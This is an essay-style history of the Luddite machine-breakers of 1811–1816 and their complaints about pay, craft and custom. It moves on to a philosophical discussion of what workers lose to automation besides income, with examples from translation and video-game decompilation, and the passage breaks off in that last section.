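# The Luddite objection to automation: craft skill, dignity and human value apart from lost income

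## The Luddites, their trades and the machines they broke

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. They were framework knitters in the East Midlands, cloth finishers called croppers in the West Riding of Yorkshire, and cotton weavers in Lancashire and Cheshire. The Luddite objection to automation, which is named after them, holds that machines can harm people by taking away their skill, their control over the work, the respect of others or the worth of what they make, even where nobody loses income. The historical Luddites were also losing income, or had good reason to expect that they would.

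### War, bread and wages

In 1807, during the war with Napoleon, the British government began issuing the Orders in Council, decrees that blockaded the European ports under French control. The United States replied in 1809 with a law closing its harbours to British ships, and the Lancashire cotton and Yorkshire woollen industries lost a large market. Then the harvests of 1810 and 1811 failed badly enough to raise food prices. The historian Randall (2006) argues in *Engines of Mischief* that these events made machinery a prominent issue, though he does not think they made machine-breaking inevitable. In April 1812 a meeting of West Riding merchants and manufacturers heard that more than £1 million worth of cloth lay unsold in warehouses.

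The stocking trade had its own boom and bust, which Richard Ryder, the Home Secretary, described to the Commons (Hansard, *HC Deb 14 February 1812*). About four years before he spoke, southern South America opened to British goods, and people with no other connection to the trade bought knitting frames to rent out. Two years later the South American market began to fail, and manufacturers discharged many of their workers.

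In a letter of February 1812, transcribed by the National Archives in *Why did the Luddites protest?*, the magistrate Robert Baker explained how the slump reached people who still had work. In many places a fifth of the frame workers had no work. Some hosiers, the merchants who ordered and sold the stockings, offered these people work at reduced rates. Hosiers who paid the higher rates were then undersold in London and made "new arrangements", which angered all the workmen just as corn became scarce. Baker thought resentment of the underpaying hosiers was the main motive for the attacks. Binfield (2004) takes a similar view of all three regions in *Writings of the Luddites*, arguing that blocked trade and expensive food threatened textile workers at least as much as machines did, and that machines were simply the easiest targets.

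### Framework knitters in the Midlands

A stocking frame was a knitting machine that one person worked by hand. It was already old by 1811, as about a hundred frames were in use in Nottingham by 1664, according to Knitting Together's *The Foundation of the Knitting Industry*, a heritage history of the trade. Most knitters then worked in villages around the towns, and hosiers paid them by the piece. Most rented their frames by the week and owed the rent even if they had produced no stockings. Randall notes that the knitters liked to think of themselves as artisans but struggled to keep any real autonomy.

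The skilled part of the job was shaping a stocking to the leg on the frame itself, which made it "full-fashioned" and gave it finished edges. A wide frame had more needles in a row and produced a broad flat sheet of fabric. Knitters had long used wide frames to make pantaloons and other articles. People objected only when hosiers had stockings made on them. Workers cut the pieces for these stockings, known in the trade as cut-ups, from the sheet and sewed them together. According to Knitting Together's *Cut and Sew (Cut Ups)*, cutting broke the mesh of continuous loops, so the edges unravelled unless they were carefully oversewn, and the seams were bulkier.

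Cut-ups took less time and much less skill. Women and apprentices could make them after little training, and hosiers paid less for them. Hosiers also employed "colts", people who had not completed the customary seven-year apprenticeship, and some paid workers in goods instead of cash. John Smith, a Nottingham member of Parliament, estimated in the February debate that payment in goods could cost a man five of his twenty shillings a week, because masters overvalued the goods.

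The knitter's machine had not been replaced, but buyers could now get stockings that looked like his without paying for the skilled work of shaping them. The *Nottingham Review*, a local newspaper, wrote in December 1811 that men were breaking the frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because the goods made on them were worthless, deceived the eye and disgraced the trade. Leicester workmen in the 1840s still blamed cut-ups for their poor wages, according to British History Online's *The City of Leicester*, although an 1843 estimate put a man's earnings at 11 or 12 shillings a week on a wide frame, against 7 on an older narrow one.

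The frame-breakers often chose their targets with care. At Bulwell in November 1811 they smashed a hosier's wide frames and left his standard frames alone, though they also wrecked his furniture. Later that month they also broke standard frames if the owner paid reduced prices, and in some instances because women worked them, so defending the craft partly meant keeping other people out of it. Not every attack fit a principle. In January 1812 masked men broke five frames in George Ball's workshop at Lenton, although all five were working at the full price, according to the reward poster, which included a statement from Ball's own workmen.

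### Croppers in Yorkshire

Woollen cloth comes off the loom with a rough surface. To smooth it, a cropper raised the loose fibres, called the nap, and cut them level with hand shears. According to Spartacus Educational's *Cloth Dressers*, the shears were four feet long and weighed about 40 pounds; Binfield gives 40 to 50. A careless stroke could spoil a piece that other people had already spun and woven. Croppers served seven years as apprentices and earned good wages. The historian Richard Jones, whose research the University of Cambridge (2012) reported, calls them an elite whose position rested on old laws about who could enter a trade. He estimates that the Luddites never numbered more than a couple of thousand, in an industry that employed a million.

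Two machines threatened the croppers. Parliament had banned the first, the gig mill, which raised the nap, in the mid-sixteenth century, under Edward VI. Some clothiers used gig mills anyway, and croppers spent years trying to have the ban enforced. They lost in 1809, when Parliament repealed the old statutes on the woollen trade. The second machine, the shearing frame, was a recent invention that mechanised the cutting. William Horsfall installed shearing frames in his mill at Marsden, near Huddersfield, in 1807, and other large manufacturers followed from 1809.

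A hand shop might have survived next to such mills in good times, but in a depression its costs were too high, and the small master dressers who owned these shops reluctantly bought machines as well. One of them, James Brook of Honley, took his new shearing frame apart because he feared an attack. The Luddites came anyway, smashed the frame and left all his hand shears undamaged. But at Linthwaite in March 1812, a band broke ten pairs of shears along with a brushing machine.

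Sources disagree about whether hand-finished cloth was better. Binfield writes that the machines could not match its quality, while an older economic history, *The Industrial Revolution*, says the machines' work was "cheaper and better". Neither gives a measurement, so the croppers' case on quality is weaker than that of the knitters, who could point to a seam that frayed. The effect on employment is less doubtful. The gig mill raised the nap and the shearing frame cut it, so the two machines covered both parts of the cropper's job. By the 1820s few croppers could find work in the woollen industry.

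### Weavers in Lancashire and Cheshire

A handloom weaver worked at home, throwing a shuttle back and forth through the lengthwise threads, and was paid by the piece. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but the early versions worked poorly, and an attempt to use them in Manchester ended in 1791 when the factory burned down in suspicious circumstances. By 1811 improved looms could weave coarse calico, a plain cotton cloth, at a profit. Larger manufacturers began to install them in factories and drive them by steam.

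Piece rates for handloom weavers were already falling, and in 1808 Parliament had rejected a bill for a minimum wage. The new looms also threatened to end weaving at home. A weaver who followed the work into a factory would have to keep the factory's hours. The movement here was also more mixed than elsewhere. Attacks on looms overlapped with food riots and radical politics, and coal miners joined in, although the looms did not threaten their work.

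A handbill printed in Manchester in March 1812 and signed "An Old Weaver" also gave the standard economic reply to the weavers' complaint. It claimed that machinery had quadrupled employment in spinning and weaving, partly because children could now earn their keep, and that cheap cloth benefited everyone who bought it. It compared the machine-breakers to ferrymen who rioted when a new bridge opened over the Thames. The handbill discussed only jobs and prices, and not whether the new work was as good to do as the old.

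### From Arnold to York, 1811–1816

Frame-breaking predated the Luddites. Knitters in London smashed frames in the 1710s in a dispute over apprentices, and in the late 1770s Nottinghamshire knitters destroyed about 300 belonging to Samuel Need, an employer who had testified against them in Parliament. Griffin covers both cases in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* and also describes the Luddite campaign's mild beginning. In February and early March 1811, knitters at Arnold, a village near Nottingham, disabled frames without damaging them by removing the jack-wires, which they left in churches to be held until the owners behaved better.

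The owners did not give way, and on 11 March knitters gathered in Nottingham to protest. That night a crowd at Arnold broke 50 or 60 frames. Later that month the hosiers recommended a return to the old prices for full-fashioned work. This kept the peace over the summer, but trade worsened and many hosiers ignored the agreement. In November the attacks resumed on a larger scale. The government sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottingham in under four weeks, which Ryder called the largest force ever needed for a local disturbance. By February 1812 the knitters had broken nearly 1,000 frames.

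Ryder then asked Parliament to make frame-breaking punishable by death. A law of 1788 already punished it with up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. The poet Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords (Hansard, *HL Deb 27 February 1812*). He described the goods from the new frames as inferior work, fit only for export, but said the deeper cause of the riots was the war. The *Frame Breaking Act* became law on 20 March and was to last until March 1814. It imposed death on anyone who broke a stocking or lace frame, or who forced their way into a building intending to do so. It did not cover the shearing frame or the cotton power loom, by then the main targets in the north. Randall judges that the Act was as useless for prosecutions as the earlier law, because informants had warned that they would not give evidence that could get a man hanged. But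 he credits the Act and the extra troops with changing the mood in the Midlands.

By then the attacks had moved north. Croppers around Huddersfield began their attacks on 22 February, and by early April most small shops in the area had lost their shearing frames or taken them down, which left the large mills as targets. On the night of 11–12 April some 130 to 150 men attacked Rawfolds Mill, where the owner, William Cartwright, was waiting with five soldiers and four of his workmen. The fight lasted twenty minutes, according to History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites*. The attackers never got in, and two of them died of their wounds. On 28 April four men shot William Horsfall as he rode home from Huddersfield market, and he died two days later.

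The Lancashire and Cheshire attacks peaked in the same weeks. On 20 April, the defenders of a weaving factory at Middleton killed five rioters. Four days later, a crowd burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms.

A special commission, a court convened for a particular set of cases, passed eight death sentences at Lancaster in May 1812, several of them for food riots. Another sat at York in January 1813. There, one of the four men who had ambushed Horsfall gave evidence against the other three, who were hanged within two days of their trial. Fourteen more men, including some who had attacked Rawfolds Mill, were hanged on 16 January.

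Binfield attributes the end of Luddism to the withdrawal of the Orders in Council, the use of spies and soldiers, some wage concessions and a fall in food prices, and he infers that machinery alone cannot have been the main cause of the anger. This is persuasive for the Midlands, where frame-breaking rose and fell with trade, but less certain for Yorkshire, where the hangings alone might have been enough to end the movement. The last great attack, on 28 June 1816, also followed a pay cut. Sixteen men broke into the Loughborough factory of the lace manufacturer John Heathcoat, whose firm had cut wages by a third, and wrecked more than fifty machines, as Navickas recounts in *Loughborough Luddism and the Pentrich Rising*.

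### What "Luddite" came to mean

In the story that circulated in 1811, Ned Ludd was a stocking-maker's apprentice who was scolded for knitting too loosely. When he was told to "square his needles" (adjust the frame), he flattened the mechanism with a hammer. Workers in all three regions signed threatening letters with his name, and newspapers spread the name across the country.

"Luddite" later became an insult. Randall traces the image of Luddites as blind enemies of machinery to the Victorians' pride in industry. Smith writes in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd* that the word can now be a joke about someone who cannot work the mute button, or an accusation that someone stubbornly opposes anything new. Opponents of Arthur Scargill, who led the British miners' strike in the 1980s, called him a "pithead Luddite", although he was not fighting against technology.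 The insult also fits the framework knitters badly, since they earned their living on machines.

If every knitter, cropper and weaver had kept full pay for life after the new machines and methods arrived, which of their complaints would have remained? Do those complaints also apply to people whose work generative AI can now do?

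## What the Luddites' own writings complained of

Luddites wrote declarations, ballads and threatening letters, many of which survive because magistrates sent them to the Home Office in London. Other textile workers pursued similar aims lawfully, through petitions and public meetings, and signed their own names. Both groups mixed complaints about money with complaints about bad workmanship and broken rules, often in the same sentence. These complaints have to be separated to work out which objections would have remained if nobody had lost any pay.

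### The Declaration of 1 January 1812

The fullest statement of the Midlands case is a declaration "By the Framework knitters", dated 1 January 1812 and signed from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest". *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812*, on the Marxists Internet Archive, reproduces a slightly shortened text.

The author began by claiming that a charter from Charles II empowered the knitters to break any frame that made goods "in a fraudulent and deceitful manner", and to destroy the goods. Charles II did charter a Company of Framework Knitters, in 1663. Binfield (2004) explains in *Luddites and Luddism* that the Company could inspect work, license apprentices and prosecute people who sold substandard goods or undercut prices. As recently as 1808 it had won a case at King's Bench against a man named William Payne, because he had started his own business although he was not a freeman.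 The author stretched these powers of inspection and prosecution to cover breaking frames at night.

The author then declared the 1788 act against frame-breaking "null and void" because its promoters had deceived Parliament about their motives. The author complained that the act's protection let unprincipled people make deceitful goods "to the discredit and utter ruin of our trade". This complaint does not separate the loss of reputation from the loss of livelihood.

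The author then threatened that the knitters would break all frames that made "spurious articles" and all frames whose owners did not pay the prices that masters and workmen had agreed. The author condemned two cheap grades of lace net, "single press" and "two course hole", each made on a different kind of frame, and demanded the prices settled in 1810 for the first and in 1809 for the second. Employers were to pay for net by the rack, a fixed count of meshes, so that they could not use a vague measure to get extra work. Silk goods had to match the gauge, or fineness, of the frame, and makers had to mark their work by quality. Finally, the author threatened to destroy any frame "of whatsoever description" whose worker was not paid in coin.

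About half of these demands concern the goods and half concern pay, but the only one that applied to every frame in the trade was about pay.

### A ballad, a public meeting and a threat

A copy of the ballad "General Ludd's Triumph", dated 27 January 1812, reached the Home Office, and Luddite Bicentenary's *Song 'General Ludd's Triumph', Nottinghamshire* (2012) has all the verses. The balladeer insisted that Ludd's anger was "entirely confined to wide frames" and to employers who cut the old prices. In the song, the trade votes unanimously to condemn the frames to death, and Ludd is only the executioner. He will sheathe his sword when custom and law secure "full fashioned work at the old fashion'd price", a demand that links quality to pay as closely as the Declaration did.

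The ballad ends with the hope that "colting, and cutting, and squaring" will no longer "deprive honest workmen of bread". Colting was the hiring of colts, cutting was the making of cut-ups, and squaring was apparently another short cut. All three were offences against the craft, but the harm the balladeer named was hunger. An earlier line, "Let the haughty no longer the humble oppress", is harder to reduce to lost income.

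On 17 February, three days after Ryder spoke in the Commons, 106 deputies of the framework knitters met at a Nottingham inn and passed resolutions signed by their chairman, Joseph Herbert, and secretary, Gravener Henson. Luddite Bicentenary's *Address “To the Framework-Knitters of the British Empire,” Nottingham* (2012) prints them in full. The deputies put the war first among the causes of their distress. They condemned cut-ups and the cheap grades of net, and asked for a law requiring makers to mark stockings by gauge and quality. They resolved that payment in goods was "void of every honorable principle" and cost many workmen half their earnings, twice the share John Smith had estimated in Parliament. In a note below the signatures, the committee recommended taking employers of colts to court. A law of Elizabeth I fined a master forty shillings a month for each worker who had not served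 a seven-year apprenticeship.

The deputies nowhere asked for a higher rate of pay. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 had banned collective bargaining, so men who signed their names had good reason to write about fraud on the public and damage to the revenue instead. Anonymity allowed the Declaration and the ballad to discuss prices frankly.

In *The Luddites*, Russell (1906) transcribed an anonymous letter to three men named Trevit, Biddles and Bowler, dated 16 February and almost certainly from the same year. The writer, "Joe Firebrand", accused them of opposing "the publick good by working those bad articles", meaning the same cheap nets. He gave them fourteen days to finish the work on their frames and threatened to burn their houses if they carried on after that. The letter does not mention pay, and of all the Nottinghamshire texts it comes closest to a complaint about quality alone.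 But the writer also claimed to have risked his life "for the good of the Trade", which presumably included what the trade earned.

Frame-breakers also acted on the complaint about training. Russell quotes a contemporary account of the disturbances in which some frames at Kimberley, near Nottingham, "were destroyed" because their holder had reportedly taught people to knit without binding them as apprentices.

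### Yorkshire and the north-west

Yorkshire cloth workers had complained in print a generation earlier, when scribbling machines, which combed out wool before spinning, began to replace hand work. Their case, in UMass Dartmouth's *A Petition Against Machinery by Yorkshire Cloth Workers 1786* (2017), is mainly a calculation of lost jobs. They wrote that one machine running day and night did the work of twenty men and needed eight to tend it, so each machine put twelve out of work, and they estimated the total at 4,000. They also worried that their children would have no trade to grow up in. They wrote much less about the quality of cloth than the knitters later did about the quality of stockings.

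By 1812 the croppers had lost the old statute against gig mills, and some Yorkshire writers had stopped asking for laws to be enforced. In a leaflet that Binfield quotes, "General Ludd Commander of the Army of Redressers" called on croppers, weavers and the public to take up arms and throw off "the hateful Yoke of a Silly Old Man", George III. A letter of 20 March to the Huddersfield magistrate Joseph Radcliffe imitated a court summons and complained about his power. Navickas's *The search for ‘General Ludd’* (2005) describes how the "Soliciter to General Ludd" ordered Radcliffe to stop acting as a magistrate or face "all Destruction possible".

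Pride in the trade is clearest in "The Cropper's Song", which praises "cropper lads of high renown" who strike down "each haughty tyrant". Huddersfield croppers reputedly sang it in February 1812. But according to Mainly Norfolk's *The Cropper Lads*, the words appeared in print in a book by Frank Peel in 1895, so later admirers could have improved them in the eighty years between.

North-western writers tended to look at the wider economy. In a letter of 26 April 1812, which Navickas discusses, the sender threatened to burn the steam looms. He addressed the letter to insurance agents in Wigan because he understood that insurers would bear part of the loss. On the same day Colonel Ralph Fletcher, a Bolton magistrate, wrote to the Home Office about a letter from a committee of local weavers. He disliked Luddites, but in Luddite Bicentenary's *Colonel Ralph Fletcher updates the Home Office about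 affairs in Bolton* (2012) he concedes that the weavers' wages were "much lower than formerly". In 1808, after Parliament rejected the minimum wage, weavers at Royton, near Manchester, told fellow workers in a handbill reproduced by The National Archives that the war had caused their distress and only peace would end it.

### Sorting the complaints

| Complaint | Kind | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Bad goods | Both | Cheap imitations pulled down prices and drove off customers. They also cheated the buyer and shamed the trade. |
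| Untrained labour | Both | Colts worked for less. They also practised a trade without having earned the right to it. |
| Broken custom | Both | The customs included rates of pay. Workers also objected that masters changed the rules without the trade's consent. |
| Low pay and payment in goods | Mainly economic | The loss was in shillings, although workers also called payment in goods dishonest. |
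| Food prices | Mainly economic | Bread took more of each wage, although crowds also believed in a fair price. |

People who believed in a fair price followed rules when they enforced it. Navickas cites an Oldham diarist who watched a crowd come into the town in October 1799 and give dealers three days' notice to lower their prices. When the time was up, people seized the meal on its way to market and sold it at the price they thought right. Full wages would have removed most of the hardship behind such riots, but perhaps not all of the anger at dealers.

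Two of the complaints about custom and goods could largely remain even if workers were fully compensated. A knitter with a guaranteed income could still object that hosiers were deceiving the public and had broken an agreement unilaterally. The Yorkshire writers' hatred of "tyrants" would also remain, but it was aimed at ministers, magistrates and overbearing masters, whom people could hate even without the machines.

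### Cut-ups

The complaint about cut-ups shows how closely money and pride were connected. The February meeting resolved that manufacturers' deceptions had "almost destroyed" the credit of several branches of the trade. The deputies argued that if customers stopped trusting English stockings, the business would go to "Foreign Artisans". Economists now call this problem asymmetric information. The seller knows the quality and the buyer does not, so good work cannot command a good price. The cheap stockings also undersold the shaped ones, so even a knitter who had never made a cut-up could lose wages because of them.

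The deputies objected to cut stockings that passed for shaped ones, not to cutting cloth as such, since they exempted breeches and waistcoat pieces. For net, they wanted Parliament to ban the deceptive kinds or, if it refused, to have every piece stamped with its real quality. An accurate stamp on cut-up stockings would have ended the deception and protected the reputation of good ones. But people could still have chosen the cheaper pair, so the pressure on wages could have continued.

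If the hosiers had guaranteed every knitter's wages but kept selling cut-ups without a stamp, they would still have been cheating buyers, and the knitters would still have belonged to a trade with a bad name. The *Nottingham Review* complained about the trade's bad name when it called the goods a disgrace. The deputies came close to the same complaint when they warned that cut-ups were reducing the plain and ribbed branches to "the lowest ebb of Degradation". But they were describing branches of manufacture rather than the knitters, and a few words later they called the same branches "lucrative".

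A knitter who moved from shaped stockings to flat cloth stopped using the hardest part of his skill, whatever his wages. He may well have minded this loss, but the knitters who wrote in 1812 defended the shaped stocking and its price without mentioning any enjoyment in shaping it.

### A property in skill

The complaint about colts rested on artisans' belief, described by the historian John Rule, that a completed apprenticeship gave a man a kind of property in his skill. A boy gave up seven years of ordinary wages in return for training and the right to practise the trade. The Elizabethan statute excluded anyone who had not done the same. A hosier who hired colts therefore took something from every apprenticed knitter, even if he dismissed nobody, because he gave colts a right that the knitters had served seven years to earn.

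A knitter's skill was an unusual kind of property, because its owner could not sell it or leave it in a will, and it kept its value only while the whole trade kept other people out. The dispute set this property against the frame owner's property in the machine. In *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural ‘Task–scapes’ in 1812*, Navickas applies to Luddism E. P. Thompson's remark that the two sides in poaching disputes held "alternative definitions of property rights". Parliament soon chose between the definitions when it repealed the wage and apprenticeship clauses of the Elizabethan statute in 1813–1814, as the collection *British Working Class Movements* records.

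A lifetime income would have replaced part of this property, the higher wages that a closed trade was supposed to bring, but not the apprenticed men's say over who entered the trade and what counted as proper work. They had held that say in common, and no single knitter could have sold it.

### What historians make of the motives

Thompson called Luddism the "crisis point in the abrogation of paternalist legislation". He meant that Parliament was dismantling old laws on wages and trades, and workers were defending the moral order behind them. The dates support him, since Parliament refused the weavers a minimum wage in 1808 and repealed the woollen statutes in 1809. The Nottinghamshire writers' constant appeals to charter and custom support him too. Thompson also saw Luddism as a revolutionary movement, and the Yorkshire leaflet is much better evidence for that than anything from Nottingham.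 Malcolm Thomis, by contrast, thought the Luddites were limited and apolitical.

Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Binfield explains that strikes were impractical when workshops were scattered across whole districts, and that workers had used machine-breaking as a tactic since the seventeenth century, as when weavers in Spitalfields, London, destroyed "engines" in 1675. In a letter from Nottingham, Robert Baker reported that the frame-breakers seldom touched other property, and that after one of them carried off some cloths at Clifton, they were returned the next day. His account fits Hobsbawm's description, since men might show such restraint towards employers they expected to go on working for.

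Hobsbawm was describing the Luddites' method and Thompson was describing their aim, so both can be right. Their accounts conflict only over whether the knitters would have given up their rules for a good enough price. The evidence is mixed. In the spring of 1811 the hosiers' promise of the old prices brought several months of peace, which suggests that price mattered most. But George Ball's frames were working at the full price when masked men broke them.

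Randall takes custom more seriously than Hobsbawm did. In *Captain Swing*, a study of the farm labourers who broke threshing machines around 1830, Hobsbawm and George Rudé treated attachment to custom as a limit on what labourers could imagine. Randall follows disputes over customary rules from the mid-eighteenth century to the 1830s and finds workers who defended those rules deliberately and made sacrifices to do so. This long record makes it difficult to see the attacks of 1811 as a sudden panic about new machines. The record does not show whether workers valued custom apart from income, because wage rates were among the customs.

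Binfield works from the Luddites' own writings and argues that the Luddites in each region appealed to whatever authority they had. The knitters had a charter, so they wrote in legal terms and asked the rest of society to recognise rules it had once approved. The croppers had one specific statute, and after its repeal they had nothing comparable to cite. Binfield admits it would be hard to prove that the charter kept the knitters moderate. Still, his comparison is a reason not to treat the Declaration as representing all Luddites, since a cropper could not have written it.

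Navickas looks for local causes, taking as her case study Horbury, near Wakefield, where up to 300 men set fire to Joseph Foster's woollen mill on 9 April 1812. An act of 1809 had enclosed the common land there, and Foster's son received much of it. The enclosure closed or diverted old footpaths, and in July 1811 four labourers were arrested for pulling down a wall across a road. The men who burned the mill may have had grievances beyond the shearing frames. Navickas also uses the diary of Matthew Tomlinson, a local farmer, who wrote in April 1812 that everyone was talking of attacks on threshing machines, although he believed no farm worker in the neighbourhood was out of a job. This is a rare report of hostility to a machine without unemployment, but Tomlinson owned a threshing machine himself, and Navickas suggests that people also blamed the machines for high grain prices. She calls her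 evidence for rural Luddism "impressionistic".

Richard Jones concluded that the Luddites were guarding the privileges of an elite. He drew on trial papers, oral testimony, parliamentary papers and Home Office reports, mostly on Yorkshire. Apart from large, planned attacks such as Rawfolds, most bands had between four and ten members, according to the University of Cambridge. Unskilled workers had been losing jobs to machines for years and saw little reason to join. Jones says that after seven years as apprentices, the croppers tended to feel that they were "owed a living".

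This fits the croppers well but the framework knitters less well, because many knitters were poor and had far less to protect. The size of a raiding party also does not measure support for its aims, since a conviction could mean transportation or death. Deputies from dozens of towns and villages came to the February meeting and asked for much of what the balladeer had. Jones is still right that the Luddites did not speak for the working class as a whole, since their complaints about colts were complaints about other workers.

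### What the documents cannot show

Nobody knows who wrote most of these texts. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* shows that a proclamation in Ned Lud's name threatened informers with death on 23 December 1811. Machine-breakers also swore oaths of secrecy. A threatening letter might have come from a committee or from one angry man. Testimony is not much more reliable. Thomas Whittaker, a silk weaver from Stockport, told the authorities of plans to raise 500,000 men across seven counties, but Navickas notes that he may have been a spy.

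The surviving papers are also an uneven sample. Magistrates kept what alarmed them, so threats were more likely to survive than ordinary talk about work, and many ballads were probably sung but never written down. The writers were trying to frighten a hosier or persuade Parliament, so they had little reason to describe what a day at the frame was like or what it meant to be good at it.

The Luddites wrote about discredit, degradation, honest workmen and honourable manufacturers, words that concern a reputation people could earn and lose. They wrote little about dignity, which in the modern sense is a standing that every person has regardless of ability. The knitters claimed respect for men who had served a seven-year apprenticeship, but not for "colts", who worked at the frames without having served one.

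## How loss of craft and standing differs from loss of income

The Luddites wrote about wages and workmanship together, so their texts cannot show which complaints they would have kept on full pay. A general version of the argument makes the separation easier. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Work gives people goods other than pay.
2. Automation can take those goods away.
3. Money does not replace them.
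4. Therefore a worker who gets back every pound of lost income can still have lost something.

Automation could deprive a worker of something that money cannot replace and still do more good than harm overall. Such a loss also doesn't necessarily mean that anybody owes the worker a remedy.

The premise that money cannot replace what was lost is the easiest to attack, because people can read it in two ways. It is obviously true if it means that nobody can buy the skill of shaping a stocking. But it may be false if it means that money cannot make up for the loss even indirectly, because someone with a good income and no job has time to learn that skill or a different one.

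The compensation test is a thought experiment in which every affected worker keeps full income for life. Employers rarely offer such terms, but imagining them separates complaints about income, which would disappear, from complaints about something else, which would remain.

### Four goods besides pay

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, the political philosophers Gheaus and Herzog list four goods that work can provide besides money: excellence, social contribution, community and recognition. Excellence means developing a skill and using it to do good work. It concerns how workers relate to what they do, regardless of what others think. Social contribution means being useful to society, which often takes no special training, as with collecting rubbish. Community means doing things with others on fairly free and equal terms. Recognition is the regard of others.

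Gheaus and Herzog argue that these goods are distinct, even though many jobs supply several of them at once. For each good, they describe someone who has it but lacks most of the others, and someone who lacks only that one.

| Good | Present without most of the others | Missing while the others are present |
|---|---|---|
| Excellence | The young Karl Marx, working through difficult ideas, lonely, unrecognised and unsure whether he was any use | A person whose job does not suit her talents |
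| Social contribution | A lonely gravedigger who gets no respect and no sense of accomplishment | Some people in finance before the crash of 2008 |
| Community | A group making cheap decorations together | Managers at the top of a very hierarchical firm |
| Recognition | A lonely comedian telling sexist jokes that he does not find funny | Skilled insurance brokers with an honest new product, in an industry the public distrusts |

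Most of these people are imaginary, and the cases show only that someone can have one of the four goods without the others, not how often this happens. The possibility still matters for automation, because a machine could take away the interesting part of a job and leave the colleagues, or take away the colleagues and leave the interesting part. An employer who restored one of these goods would not have restored the rest.

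Of the four goods, recognition depends most on income. Gheaus and Herzog accept that people can earn it through achievements, contributions and even high salaries. Money replaces the part of recognition that comes from a high salary.

They limit their claim about justice to goods that very many people want as part of a good life, that have no substitute and that money cannot obtain, rather than extending it to everything people like about their jobs. If work ruins someone's clothes, the employer can make up the whole loss by paying for new ones. An employer cannot do the same for someone whose job leaves her no chance, at work or outside it, to become good at anything. They add that most people want at least some of the four goods, though not everyone wants all of them.

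Gheaus and Herzog focus on paid jobs mostly because people have little time for other activities. In *On what we should get out of work (other than money!)*, a post on the political philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, Gheaus argues that a forty-hour week, a family and the usual chores leave too little time to excel at a hobby or do much voluntary work. She and Herzog concede that a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would "significantly weaken" the case for distributing these goods through jobs, because people could afford to stop working. Full pay for life is more generous than any likely basic income, so anyone who uses the four goods to defend the Luddite objection has to address this concession.

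### Three workers on full pay

Imagine a publisher of technical manuals that buys a translation system. It lays off one translator but agrees to pay her full salary for life. It keeps another, at the same salary, to check the system's drafts. In the warehouse, a robot replaces a packer who hated his job, and he also gets full pay for life.

A laid-off translator loses her colleagues and no longer has a simple answer when people ask what she does. But she gains forty free hours a week. She can keep translating, and can choose something more interesting than pump manuals. She can also meet people through other groups. But she cannot make anyone need her translations. She might become useful in another way, such as teaching, but she would be starting again.

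The checker has kept her employer, her salary and perhaps her job title, which is nearly everything an employment survey would record. If the system makes subtle mistakes, checking its drafts may take as much judgement as translating did, and she has lost little. If the drafts are almost always right, she spends her day approving sentences she would once have written, during hours that the laid-off translator now has free. By Gheaus and Herzog's reasoning about time, the checker then has the stronger complaint, even though she kept her job and so would get nothing from even the most generous redundancy scheme.

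The packer has probably gained, because he has escaped dull, repetitive work that develops no skill, which Gheaus and Herzog count among the bad things about some jobs, and he has lost no income. He may miss his workmates, since people can hate a job and like their colleagues. If he misses nothing, the Luddite objection does not apply to him. Automation cannot take away goods that a job never supplied, so the objection is a reason to look at particular jobs rather than to oppose machines in general.

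### Standard of life and way of life

Historians of the Industrial Revolution disagreed over the same question. In 1926 Sir John Clapham attacked what he called the legend that everything had got worse for the working man. He pointed out that wages in general bought more after prices fell in 1820–21 than they had just before the wars with France. J. L. Hammond replied that Clapham's national average for farm wages gave every county equal weight, although 60 per cent of labourers lived in counties that paid less than the average. Clapham accepted the correction. Hammond and his wife Barbara later accepted that most people had probably become less poor, and suggested looking for the causes of their discontent outside strictly economic conditions.

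Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class*, argues that this debate had treated two questions as one. The first is about people's standard of life, which is measured in quantities such as wages or the amount of tea, sugar, meat and soap they consumed. The second is about their way of life, which is described, and sometimes evaluated, in terms of qualities such as family life, leisure and the discipline of work. Statisticians had inferred from higher consumption that people were happier, while social historians had inferred from unhappiness that people must have been consuming less. Neither conclusion follows, because the standard of life can rise while the way of life gets worse.

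Thompson thinks that average material standards rose slightly between 1790 and 1840, while insecurity, exploitation and misery increased. In coal mining, for example, real wages rose, but the hours grew longer and the work harder, so that a family's main earner was "worn out" before he was forty. Domestic servants also became slightly better off on average, yet a handloom weaver and his wife, close to starvation, still considered themselves superior to a "flunkey".

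The miners' case shows that wage figures can miss a serious harm, but that harm was exhaustion, which has little to do with craft. The weavers are more relevant because they ranked their standing separately from their income. They might still have accepted a servant's wages if offered the money without the job.

Thompson also reprints an address that "A Journeyman Cotton Spinner" published during a Manchester strike in 1818. The spinner complained that the large employers had agreed not to hire a man unless his last master had discharged him. A man who left over wages could not find another place nearby, and if he asked for poor relief, the parish threatened him with prison. Thompson gives special weight to one of the spinner's grievances, the loss of independence. But the spinner depended on his master because he needed the wages. With a guaranteed income he could have walked out, so compensation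 would have removed much of this complaint even though it concerned a way of life.

Describing a way of life also gives a historian more room to choose the evidence. Thompson quotes Clapham, who had marked passages in Arthur Young's travels in France for his teaching. When Clapham reread the book decades later, he found that he had marked every passage about wretched Frenchmen and skipped many about happy ones. Thompson uses this story to criticise historians who favoured cheerful evidence, but it applies equally to those who looked for misery.

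### The closure of decomp.dev

Volunteers who rebuild the source code of old video games come close to a real compensation test, because their work was a hobby and they had almost no income from it to lose. Publishers sell games as machine code, which people can hardly read. In matching decompilation, a volunteer works out what the machine code does and writes readable code that compiles into exactly the same bytes. A good match should also look like something a programmer of the period might have written, according to a description Simon Willison published on his weblog. Even a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years.

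People reverse-engineered video games for various reasons. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, mentions players looking for glitches that would let them finish a game faster, archivists recovering lost code, hobbyists who wanted to run a game on a new machine, and some who enjoyed the challenge. The website decomp.dev tracked dozens of projects. GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* explains that a percentage meter rose towards 100 as volunteers matched each piece of code.

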